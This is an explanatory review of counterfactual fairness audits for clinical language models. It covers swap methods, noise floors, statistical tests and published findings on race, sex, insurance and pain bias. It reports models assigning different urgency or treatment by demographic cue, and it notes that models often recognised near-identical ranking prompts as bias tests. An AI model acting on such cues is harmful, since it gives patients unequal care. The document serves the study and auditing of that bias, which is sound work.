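A classifier may miss more homeless women than homeless men because the word "woman" changes its answer, or because staff describe women's circumstances differently. Error rates by group can't distinguish between these causes. A counterfactual test checks for the first cause alone. The auditor runs the same note twice, changing only whether the note describes the patient as a man or a woman, and compares the answers.

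*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) used such word swaps on software that detects toxic comments. *What Do You See in this Patient?* (2021) applied the idea to encoder models that classify hospital admission notes.

A hospital can run the test without labelled notes. But a classifier that flags nobody, or one that underrates every patient's pain equally, will pass it, just as it would pass an audit that measures only gaps between groups. The test also doesn't reveal a recall gap that comes from how staff word their notes.

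### How to run the test

1. Choose the cases, which can be real notes or invented ones. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, built 9,368 cases from emergency records in Boston. They left out pregnancies, and they did not swap the sex in 22 other cases where the condition depended on it.
2. Choose the trait, such as race, and the cue that will signal it, such as a stated race or a name.
3. Write the versions of each case, changing only the cue.
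4. Run every version several times with the settings that the hospital will use. Mix the versions in random order, in case the model or its servers change during the test.
5. Pair the answers and calculate the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two answers differ.
6. Test whether the flips favour one group.

Changing only the patient's description is difficult. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a program that swaps gendered words and the words "black" and "white". It needs rules to decide whether "her" becomes "him" or "his", and a list of phrases to leave unchanged, such as "white wine". It also swaps words about other people, so a patient's mother becomes a father, but it doesn't change names. In a medical note, a careless swap could turn black stools, a sign of bleeding, into white ones, a sign of a blocked bile duct.

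A test can also start with a case that doesn't describe the patient and add one phrase. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) does this with phrases such as "Requires interpreter at triage". This avoids awkward substitutions, but any extra words can change the model's answer, so it is safer to compare two versions that each have an added phrase than to compare either with the original.

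### The instability floor

LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and worked out what it means for a flip rate.

Suppose a model flags a particular note with probability *p*. Two runs disagree if one flags the note and the other doesn't, so the instability floor for that note is

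*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The floor is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and reaches its maximum of 0.50 when *p* is 0.5. Now let the probability be *p*₁ when the note describes a man and *p*₂ when it describes a woman. The expected flip rate is

*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁) = average of the two floors + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

| Chance of a flag, man | Chance of a flag, woman | Floor, man | Floor, woman | Average floor | Expected flip rate |
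|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

If changing the patient's description raises the chance of a flag from 0.3 to 0.5, that 20-point effect adds only 4 points to the flip rate. A 10-point effect would add 1 point. A flip rate close to the floor is therefore weak evidence that a model treats the groups alike.

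The auditor also has to measure the floor for both versions. If the chance is 0.7 for the man's version and 0.9 for the other, the flip rate of 0.34 is below the man's floor of 0.42, so an auditor who measured only his floor would attribute the flips to instability alone.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases through a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, ten times each without changes, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions. Two runs of the same case disagreed on a decision 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious about controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average rate of disagreement between identical runs ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini, although the two are about the same size. If changing the patient's description changed 10% of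 decisions, that would be well above the rate for identical runs in Qwen3 4B but well below it in Phi-3 Mini.

The same team's small pilot illustrates the risk of leaving out this baseline. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid instead of a privately insured White man changed 6 of 24 decisions. Running the original description again changed 5 of 24. (An accidental difference in one prompt affected both counts, so they are only an illustration.)

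Auditors can reduce the floor by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer always gave the same answer when rerun on the same input. A model on a commercial server still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time. One reason is that such servers process requests in batches, and the batch can slightly affect how the computer rounds its calculations.

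If the hospital will run the model at a higher temperature, testing it at temperature 0 can give the wrong result. At temperature 0, a model answering a yes-or-no question picks the more likely option, so a change in description that moves the chance of a flag from 0.49 to 0.51 always flips the answer, while one that moves it from 0.55 to 0.95 never does. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of Haiku's floor, but that is also a fair test only if the hospital will use the majority of five answers.

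Many models also accept a seed, a number that fixes their random choices. Using the same seed for both versions removes some of the noise, but the flip rate can't then be compared with a floor measured across different seeds. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested a model called Ministral 3 14B both ways. Its floor for recommending a strong opioid was 16.0%. Changing the patient's name altered the decision in 8.6% of pairs with the same seed and in 18.9% of pairs with different seeds, and only the second rate can fairly be compared with the floor.

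Small changes in wording that have nothing to do with the patient can also change a model's answers, and rerunning identical text doesn't measure this effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, which changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. They recommend comparing every swap with a paraphrase that alters a similar number of words.

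Comparing gender swaps with paraphrases is a useful check on claims of bias, but similar flip rates don't show that a model is unbiased. If the paraphrases flip answers equally in both directions and the gender swaps nearly always lower the urgency assigned to women, the gender swaps do more harm. Flip rates also miss changes that don't alter the final answer, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues found that measures based on those probabilities were much better at detecting effects, though some commercial LLMs don't provide them.

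### Testing the direction of the flips

The McNemar test uses only the pairs in which the answer flipped. Suppose an auditor runs 400 notes once as a man and once as a woman:

| | Woman flagged | Woman not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Man flagged | 150 | 28 |
| Man not flagged | 12 | 210 |

The flip rate is 10% (40 of 400). If the description made no difference, each of the 40 flips would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would then be about 1.7%, which is good evidence that the classifier flags men more readily. With a split of 20 to 20, the flip rate would still be 10%, but there would be no sign that the classifier flags one sex more readily than the other.

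The test doesn't require a separate measurement of the floor, because random flips should split evenly between the two directions. One run of each version is enough if there are many cases. But if there are only four flips, they have a 12.5% chance of all going the same way at random.

A model can have a high flip rate without consistently favoring men or women. In their triage audit, Young and Matthews measure the direction of flips by dividing the number that gave the woman the less urgent rating by the number that gave it to the man. The model with the highest flip rate had a ratio close to 1.

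Opposite effects can also cancel out. A model might rate women as less urgent when they have chest pain and as more urgent when they have abdominal pain. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this problem 2,000 times for each number of cases. The table shows how often the McNemar test found a significant difference.

| Cases | No effect | Chance of a flag 10 points higher in every case | 10 points higher in half, 10 points lower in half |
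|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

With 300 cases, the test nearly always detected a consistent shift but almost never detected opposite shifts. An auditor who suspects opposite shifts can decide beforehand to test chest pain and abdominal pain separately.

The other remedy is to run each case many times, but this takes a lot of computation. If the chance of a flag is 0.3 for the man and 0.5 for the woman, ten runs of each version give a margin of error of about 42 points on the 20-point difference. Reducing the margin to 20 points takes about 45 runs of each.

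### How the cue changes the result

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested four ways of signalling that a user is Black or White: stating it, giving a first name, writing in African American English, and including an earlier conversation with someone from that group. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues indicated racial differences in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

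They also checked whether each cue indicated the same direction as most cues. An audit based on a single cue would have disagreed with the majority in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, so these figures measure inconsistency rather than error.

Part of the explanation is that models often don't recognise the cue. The researchers asked each model to infer the user's race and counted how often it answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user:

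| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, depending on the list of names | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

A test that uses names may therefore find no difference because the model didn't associate the names with a race. But a cue can also change a model's answers when the model doesn't infer race from it. The third model, OLMo 2, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers differed more by dialect than those of the other two models. It may have been responding to the grammar or the informal style. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the results for each separately.

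Stating the patient's race means the model doesn't have to infer it from a name, but Young and Matthews point out that it may prompt a more careful answer than the model would ordinarily give. Names also carry other associations, such as social class, so a test needs several for each group. Young and Matthews's pain audit used two White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, as the reference patients. On a 10-point scale, Gemma 3 12B rated the other patients' pain 0.133 points higher than Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Walsh's. If Baker had been the only reference, the model would have appeared to underrate White men's pain.

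Which cue changes a rating can depend on the model. In their triage audit, Young and Matthews changed the patient's name and stated gender, together and separately. Changing both made Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 rate women as less urgent more often than men. Changing only the stated gender had the same effect on DeepSeek, but Gemini's lower urgency ratings were then split evenly between women and men.

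Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower cue in *MEDEQUALQA*, changing only the pronouns "he", "she" and "they". They compared GPT-4.1's written reasoning instead of its answers. The average similarity was 0.82, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the reasoning is when the model runs twice on identical text.

### Rating patients or ranking them

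The form of the question can also affect the result. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the same thing happens in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and signalled race and gender only by name, with five names for each combination.

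The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. The result is less certain for triage, because the ranking test could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.23 places or more in a list of four, and the largest shift in the charity study was 0.067.

Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, which was comparable to or larger than any difference between name groups. An auditor who always listed the man first could therefore mistake an effect of position for an effect of sex.

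When the four candidates differed in only one detail (name, hobby or neighbourhood), the models ranked them equally every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Ranking nearly identical patients side by side therefore reveals little about how a model would treat them in practice. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings only by mixing in candidates of different quality.

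They also added artificial biases to the triage rankings to check that their method could find them. The method measured an added gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Without such a check, a finding of no bias may only mean that the test was too weak to detect one.

Another safeguard is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. In their pain audit, Young and Matthews could rule out a one-point difference in pain ratings, but their first experiment could not rule out a difference of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

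Most clinical classifiers process one note at a time and return a category, so the test should submit notes one at a time and record the category for each. If the hospital's software will rank a waiting list, the auditor has to test rankings as well.

### Traits that may rightly change the answer

A classifier can be right to change its answer when only the patient's description changes. *What Do You See in this Patient?* treats age and gender as real risk factors for some illnesses as well as possible sources of bias. For example, a good classifier may well answer differently if the patient in a note about chest pain is 75 rather than 25. Yang and colleagues likewise caution that their method measures whether a model is sensitive to a trait, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate.

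An auditor therefore has to decide which differences are acceptable before seeing the results, ideally with clinicians who don't know the model's answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues made such a list. For example, they accept an earlier follow-up appointment for a patient who speaks limited English, but not a later one. They accept no differences based on insurance in decisions about pain relief or urgency. No clinician had approved the list, so another team might reasonably make a different one.

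Some changes to a patient's description contradict the rest of the case. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a race and sex to 150 exam questions, which changed 20.3% of six models' answers. If a question didn't already open with a description of the patient, their software also gave the patient's age as 45, even when the case was about a newborn. Some of the changed answers may therefore be reasonable reactions to a contradiction. The researchers call the exercise a stress test rather than a clean causal experiment.

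### Why a swapped word is not a different patient

Some philosophers and legal scholars have a deeper objection to counterfactual tests. They doubt that it makes sense to imagine changing only a person's race, as a common account of causation requires. On that account, race caused worse treatment if the person would have been treated better "had their race and only their race been different" (*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, 2025).

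Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that a person's race can't be changed while everything else about them stays the same, because social meanings and practices define the category. On this view, calling an act discriminatory also means judging it wrong, so detecting discrimination requires a moral theory of fair treatment as well as a measured effect. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that changing only race may make sense only if race is a biological attribute, a view that many people who study discrimination reject.

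*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* sets out three responses to the problem. The first is to change the decision-maker's perception of race rather than race itself. The second is to treat race as a cluster of components and change those. The third, Kohler-Hausmann's, is to give up on counterfactual methods for studying discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe the first approach as predominant in causal inference research, where people commonly equate the effect of perceived race with discrimination.

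The perception-based approach suits text classifiers fairly well, because the text is all they receive about the patient. Although an auditor can't change a patient's race, they can change a word in a note. If the urgency rating falls when "man" becomes "woman" and no clinical reason explains it, the hospital has found a fault, whichever theory of gender is right. The test shows only that the rating depends on those words in those cases, however, and Yang and colleagues point out that even a one-word swap may affect how a model interprets the text in ways that go beyond the trait itself.

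The objection matters most when a classifier passes the test. Replacing "White" with "Black" doesn't change any of the other differences in how staff write about the two groups, so the test can't detect bias that comes from the rest of the note. The remaining text may also still indicate the patient's original race, as Adam and colleagues found with redacted notes, which could weaken the effect of the swap.

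An auditor could rewrite more of the note to match how staff write about the other group, for example by removing a mention of reddened skin or changing "reports" to "claims". The rewritten note would be more realistic, but a change in the classifier's output would be harder to interpret. If the classifier stopped flagging a skin problem after the auditor removed the word "reddened", it might no longer have the evidence it needed.

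## What counterfactual tests of clinical language models have found

Counterfactual tests have given conflicting results for LLMs that read a patient's case and return a category, such as an urgency level or a type of painkiller. In some tests, models rated Black patients as more urgent than otherwise identical White patients. In others, race made no detectable difference. The results for sex range from no difference to a gap of 90 percentage points.

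### Race and urgency

In April 2025, Omar, Soffer and colleagues published the largest test on emergency cases, which UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* summarises. They gave nine LLMs 1,000 cases, 500 real and 500 invented, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

The 2026 review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models directed patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often than the reference patients. It puts the excess in mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients at a factor of about six to seven. The models also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes than for those with low or middle incomes. These patterns held in all nine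 models and after correction for multiple testing. The review mentions no instability floor, but random changes would not produce the same group differences in every model.

According to the review, neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences. An urgent rating may do a patient little harm, but an unnecessary invasive procedure carries real risks. Homelessness could justify keeping a patient in hospital if they have nowhere to recover, but it doesn't justify operating on them. The difference in imaging is the hardest to defend because income doesn't determine who needs a scan. The models either recommended needless scans for richer patients or failed to recommend useful ones for poorer patients.

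*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) also found that models rated Black patients as more urgent. The study used 120 emergency cases from Boston and changed only the patient's stated race. Five copies of a model first rated each case independently on the Emergency Severity Index, an American scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The table compares their median ratings for the Black and White versions, with 1,440 pairs for each model.

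| Model | Pairs with different ratings | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |

The Black version was more urgent in 462 pairs and the White version in 112. Instability alone would have split the flips about evenly.

The five copies then exchanged responses, and a final step combined their ratings into one decision. Wang and colleagues tested each model with four communication patterns and ran every combination three times. The final decisions were more urgent on average for the versions with a Black patient in 57 of the 60 runs, and there was no difference in the other three.

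The gap was small, averaging 0.044 levels across the 20 combinations, which is equivalent to moving about 5 of the 120 patients up by one level. The figure of 57 out of 60 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every run used the same 120 cases. A few cases that consistently change the models' output could produce it. The researchers present their results as descriptive estimates, without significance tests.

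Wang and colleagues argue that every model has a communication pattern that amplifies its bias. Yet on average the gap was the same before and after the discussion, so the ups and downs between patterns may be mostly noise. The researchers also tried three remedies:

| Stage or remedy | Average gap, in levels |
|---|---|
| Independent ratings | 0.044 |
| Team decision | 0.044 |
| Team decision, final step told to be fair | 0.045 |
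| Team decision, race words removed before the final step | 0.044 |
| Team decision, every copy told to correct its own bias | 0.071 |

Removing race words before the final step failed because the copies' ratings already differed by then. Leaving race out from the start closes the gap by design and changed the average error by no more than 0.04 levels. When two of the models explained their ratings, the decision differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race, so reading them would not have exposed the problem.

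It is debatable whether the shift harms anyone. Wang and colleagues consider it a harm because emergency departments have limited capacity, so moving one patient up for no clinical reason makes another wait. But the models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the triage staff had, and in four of the five models the ratings of the Black versions were slightly closer to the recorded ones. Triage staff also err in the opposite direction. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than White women to get too low a rating. A model that moves Black patients up might offset some of that error, but only if it moves the patients whom staff underrate, and the test doesn't show that it does.

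### Men, women and urgency

In their triage audit, Young and Matthews tested five models on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases that differed in the patient's first name and stated gender. The share of pairs in which the urgency rating flipped ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron 3 Super. These rates are a poor guide to how much a model disadvantages either sex, as two of the models illustrate:

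| | Gemini 3 Flash | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that flipped | 11.7% | 43.8% |
| Woman less urgent | 6.7% | 21.0% |
| Man less urgent | 5.0% | 22.8% |

Nemotron's answers flipped almost four times as often as Gemini's, but both models' net shifts were under 2 percentage points, in opposite directions. Gemini's instability floor was 0.4%, so nearly all of its flips were due to the change in the patient's description. DeepSeek V3.1 had the clearest slant, giving the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. The other two models gave it to each about equally often. (The last two rows are calculated from the published ratios between the two kinds of flip.)

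A calibration check would have missed DeepSeek's slant. When Young and Matthews compared the ratings with hospital admissions, the calibration gap between men and women was only 0.013. Asking the five models to reason step by step reduced each model's agreement with the recorded triage levels and raised the flip rate in four of them.

A study of more than 150,000 admissions at Bordeaux University Hospital found a shift similar in size to Gemini's. The same case received a less severe rating about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman, according to Young and Matthews. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran 12 versions of 190 cases through seven models and found that differences between men and women were larger in some racial groups than in others, which an audit of sex alone would have missed.

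Assigning women lower urgency is hard to justify as a general rule. Lee and colleagues note that the Emergency Severity Index guidelines contain no explicit rules based on sex or race. Underrating women's urgency could also be dangerous for some conditions. Young and Matthews cite research in which women under 50 admitted with a heart attack were more than twice as likely to die in hospital as men of the same age.

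Wong found a far larger gap, but in a single invented case. The patient described two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and seeing spots. The versions differed only in the patient's age and sex. Three models answered each version 30 times, choosing between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The table shows how often they chose the emergency room.

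| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man or woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Wong didn't separately report how often a model's decision changes when the same prompt is repeated, but the repeated runs allow an estimate. At the rates for 25-year-olds, two runs of Claude on the same version of the case would disagree about 9% of the time, while changing the patient's sex would change the decision about 90% of the time. Random variation between runs therefore doesn't explain the gap in this case. All 630 runs used the same symptoms, so they don't show how often similar gaps occur in other cases. Wong also chose cheaper models, which companies are more likely to build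 into symptom checkers, so the strongest models may behave differently.

Wong attributes the gap to a difference in diagnosis. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a rise in pressure inside the skull with no known cause, is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mainly affects women of childbearing age. Doctors usually manage it in outpatient clinics. The models tended to diagnose IIH in young women and to suggest a tumour or other mass more often in young men. The gap disappeared at age 65, when IIH is rare.

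This explanation is incomplete. GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed IIH in 20 of 30 runs for the 25-year-old woman and 16 of 30 for the man, but it chose the emergency room in 2 runs for her and 20 for him. So in at least 8 of her runs it neither diagnosed IIH nor chose the emergency room, and in at least 6 of his it did both. Claude diagnosed IIH in 26 of 30 runs for the 38-year-old woman but chose the emergency room in all 30.

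It is clinically defensible to consider IIH more readily in a young woman, but Wong argues that it is not defensible to treat her case as less urgent, because IIH can cause permanent loss of sight and the symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause. No clinician judged the answers, so the test can't establish which referral rate is right. Many of the appointment recommendations for women also included phrases such as "urgent evaluation", so the difference in advice is smaller than the table suggests. Hospital software that stores only the category would discard those phrases.

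### Psychiatric history, homelessness and insurance

Most of these tests can't show whether a change in urgency was a mistake, because they don't compare it with what happened to the patient. Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas did make that comparison, in a study that the university announced in October 2026 in *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describes the method:

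1. The researchers took emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, although only one of them later got worse.
2. They asked several LLMs which of the two should go first. With neutral clinical information, the models picked the patient who later got worse well above chance.
3. They added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again.
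4. They counted a shift away from that patient as harmful.

Young and Matthews tested 18 kinds of patient detail across 221,556 comparisons. Some of the largest effects came from a history of psychiatric emergencies, which caused harmful shifts in up to 9.5% of comparisons, and frequent emergency department visits, which caused them in up to 9.4%. Homelessness, substance use and age also caused harmful shifts. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect. The results varied greatly between models.

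A harmful shift in this test is a mistake about a real patient, but the test can't rule out that the added detail helps predict which patients get worse. If frequent visitors get worse less often than other patients who look equally sick, a model that gave them lower priority would be right on average. The test would still count only its mistakes, because the researchers added the detail to patients who did get worse.

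The evidence on wording is therefore more informative. Describing a patient as a heavy user of the emergency department caused more harmful shifts than a neutral description, such as an established patient with several chronic conditions. Across all comparisons, the stigmatizing version caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful shifts. If the two descriptions conveyed the same medical facts, no clinical reason could justify the difference. Because both versions added words to the summary, the comparison is also a partial check on instability, which Alexander doesn't report separately.

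In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested three Chinese LLMs (Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan) on 19 cases. Each case had 32 versions, covering every combination of sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, with two options for each. The models recommended referral to another hospital more often for patients who were uninsured, low-income or from an ethnic minority. They also suggested pain medicine more often for men.

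Liu and colleagues warn that the extra referrals may amount to refusing treatment. The referrals could also be requests for a specialist's opinion, which might benefit the patient, though insurance and income are not medical reasons to request one. Changing the patient's description also changed how highly the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases. Only insurance had a consistent effect, with the models ranking that diagnosis higher for insured patients in both cases where insurance made a difference.

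The study ran each version of each case 25 times, producing 45,600 answers. Its significance tests compared individual answers rather than cases, so a strong effect in a few of the 19 cases could make an overall difference significant. Without more cases or a baseline for how much answers vary when no relevant detail changes, it is hard to know whether the pattern would hold for other patients.

### Pain treatment

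Young and Matthews's pain audit, from November 2026, found no disadvantage for women or minority patients. In its first experiment, four small open models assessed six cases. The second extended the test to 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, some at more than one reasoning setting. Most models also assessed 50 cases written by a clinician for Q-Pain, a dataset for testing bias in pain treatment. The cases either stated the patient's race and sex or signalled them through the patient's name, and the researchers compared the results for each patient with those for a White man.

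None of the 1,386 comparisons in the second experiment was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant after a less strict correction within each model, and all six favoured Black patients. Four of these were differences of 0.15 to 0.17 points in pain ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. In the other two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered Black patients an opioid about 10 percentage points more often.

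For every model, the audit measured how often rerunning the same prompt changed the answer. Changing the patient's description changed answers only slightly more often, by a median of 0.5 percentage points.

Finding no significant difference does not by itself show that a model treats patients equally. Results count as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside a margin that is too small to matter. These invented results for opioid offers use a margin of 10 percentage points:

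| Difference | 90% interval | Significant? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −12 to 16 | No | No |
| 1 point | −3 to 5 | No | Yes |
| 4 points | 2 to 6 | Yes | Yes |

The first result is inconclusive because the gap could be zero or 16 points. The third result is a real difference, but it is smaller than the margin.

The pain audit provides strong evidence of equality for pain ratings and weaker evidence for opioid decisions. For ratings, Young and Matthews chose a margin of one point, half the change that patients with chronic pain typically regard as important. Every difference was equivalent to zero within that margin. On the 50 Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were also equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The table gives the results for opioid decisions on the same cases.

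| Decision | Equivalent within 10 points | Equivalent within 5 points | Margin needed to cover all 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer an opioid | 229 of 238 | 170 of 238 | 16.3 points |
| Recommend the high dose | 222 of 238 | 118 of 238 | 15.7 points |

For comparison, Young and Matthews cite an emergency department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, despite similar pain scores. The audit rules out a gap that large (11 percentage points) in the great majority of its comparisons. Some of the equality arises because nine of the 17 model configurations tested on the Q-Pain cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly offer one more often to anyone else.

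It is unclear whether the small differences in favour of Black patients are harmful. The clinician who wrote the 50 cases would offer a low dose of an opioid in all of them. Judged against that answer, DeepSeek's extra offers were correct, and the White man should have been offered an opioid more often. But one clinician's judgment does not establish a standard of care, and unnecessary opioids carry risks.

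The choice of model affected the recommended treatment far more than the patient's race or sex did. Gemma 3 recommended the high dose for the White man in 6% of answers, and Llama 3.2 did so in 93%. Gemma 3 also recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when it ran on a commercial server instead of the researchers' own computer. The numerical precision, the software and the prompt format also differed, so the cause is unclear. An audit's results may therefore not apply to a hospital that runs the same model in a different set-up.

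### Typing errors, tone and layout

A patient's writing style can also affect a model's output. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts, for example by adding typing errors, extra white space or colourful language. These changes could make LLMs' treatment recommendations less accurate. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on medical exam questions, which are very different from tasks such as judging how severe a case is. Exam questions also usually contain no typing errors.

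There is no clinical justification for a model losing accuracy because of a misplaced space. The loss becomes a form of bias if some groups of patients more often write in ways that cause it, as people writing in a second language might. A test that only changes "man" to "woman" in a cleanly written paragraph would not detect this.

The models were also consistently less accurate for women, even after the researchers removed all gender markers from the text. The remaining wording may still have indicated the patient's sex, much as clinical notes still indicate a patient's race after redaction. Or the women's cases may have been harder to judge, which would explain the gap even if the models could not detect the patients' sex.

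*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how changes in gender, style and format affect clinicians' and models' treatment decisions. The comparison helps show what a hospital would gain or lose by using a model. If an untidy message sways clinicians just as easily, replacing them with a model doesn't introduce the problem, although the model may spread it to many more patients.

### Why the results conflict

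Some of the results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted any difference in urgency, and most of the differences raised the urgency assigned to Black patients. The UT Southwestern researchers added race to the summaries of patients who got worse, and checked whether the model's choice shifted away from them. If adding the word "Black" made the model more likely to choose such a patient, its choice became more accurate, so the test would not count the shift as harmful. A model could therefore favour Black patients in the first test and show no harmful effect of race in the second.

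Researchers also differ on how large a difference matters. When the pain audit stated the patient's race, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher on average than White patients' pain, with a median difference of 0.03 points. Young and Matthews call a shift of this size clinically negligible. Wang and colleagues treat an average shift of 0.044 triage levels as evidence of unequal care. Both audits found small shifts in the same direction, but the average is less informative in triage, where patients can only move by whole levels. A few patients move up a full level, which can change who is seen first.

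The result of a test can also depend on the kind of answer it compares. In Wong's test, each model's average severity score varied by no more than one point out of ten across versions, but its choice between the emergency room and an appointment sometimes changed completely. These models could have passed an audit that compared only severity and allowed the same one-point margin as the pain audit. The pain audit's close agreement on pain ratings is therefore limited evidence about decisions with a sharp cut-off.

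Some tasks require little judgment from the model. In a pilot for the pain audit, the cases included the patient's own pain score, and the four models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Young and Matthews removed the score from the main experiments because a model that copies a number will appear unbiased. Wong's case requires far more judgment, since the symptoms fit several diagnoses and the patient's sex could determine which one the model chooses.

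Stating a patient's race may also have a different effect from implying it. When only a name signalled race in the pain audit, the tendency to rate Black patients' pain higher was weaker and appeared in 12 of 17 configurations. Vohra and Ravikiran used names and found no significant differences in triage, whereas Wang and colleagues stated the patient's race and found a pattern. Stating race may make models more careful, as Young and Matthews suggest, or the names may have been a weaker signal.

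Newer models may be less biased in some tasks. Q-Pain found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated groups defined by race and gender differently, while the models in the pain audit showed almost no differences on cases from the Q-Pain dataset. But the two studies analysed their results differently, and newer models are not reliably fair. Wong's three models were newer than many of those in the pain audit and produced the largest gap in any of these tests.

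Noise can explain some of the disagreement, but not the largest effects. The gap in Claude's referrals and Gemini's changed answers in the triage audit both far exceeded the models' random variation. In the pain audit, most changes were close to the level expected from noise. The number of cases is a separate limit, because running one case hundreds of times reduces random error for that case but provides no information about others. Wong's 630 runs and the Chinese study's 45,600 answers are therefore less informative about patients in general than their totals suggest.

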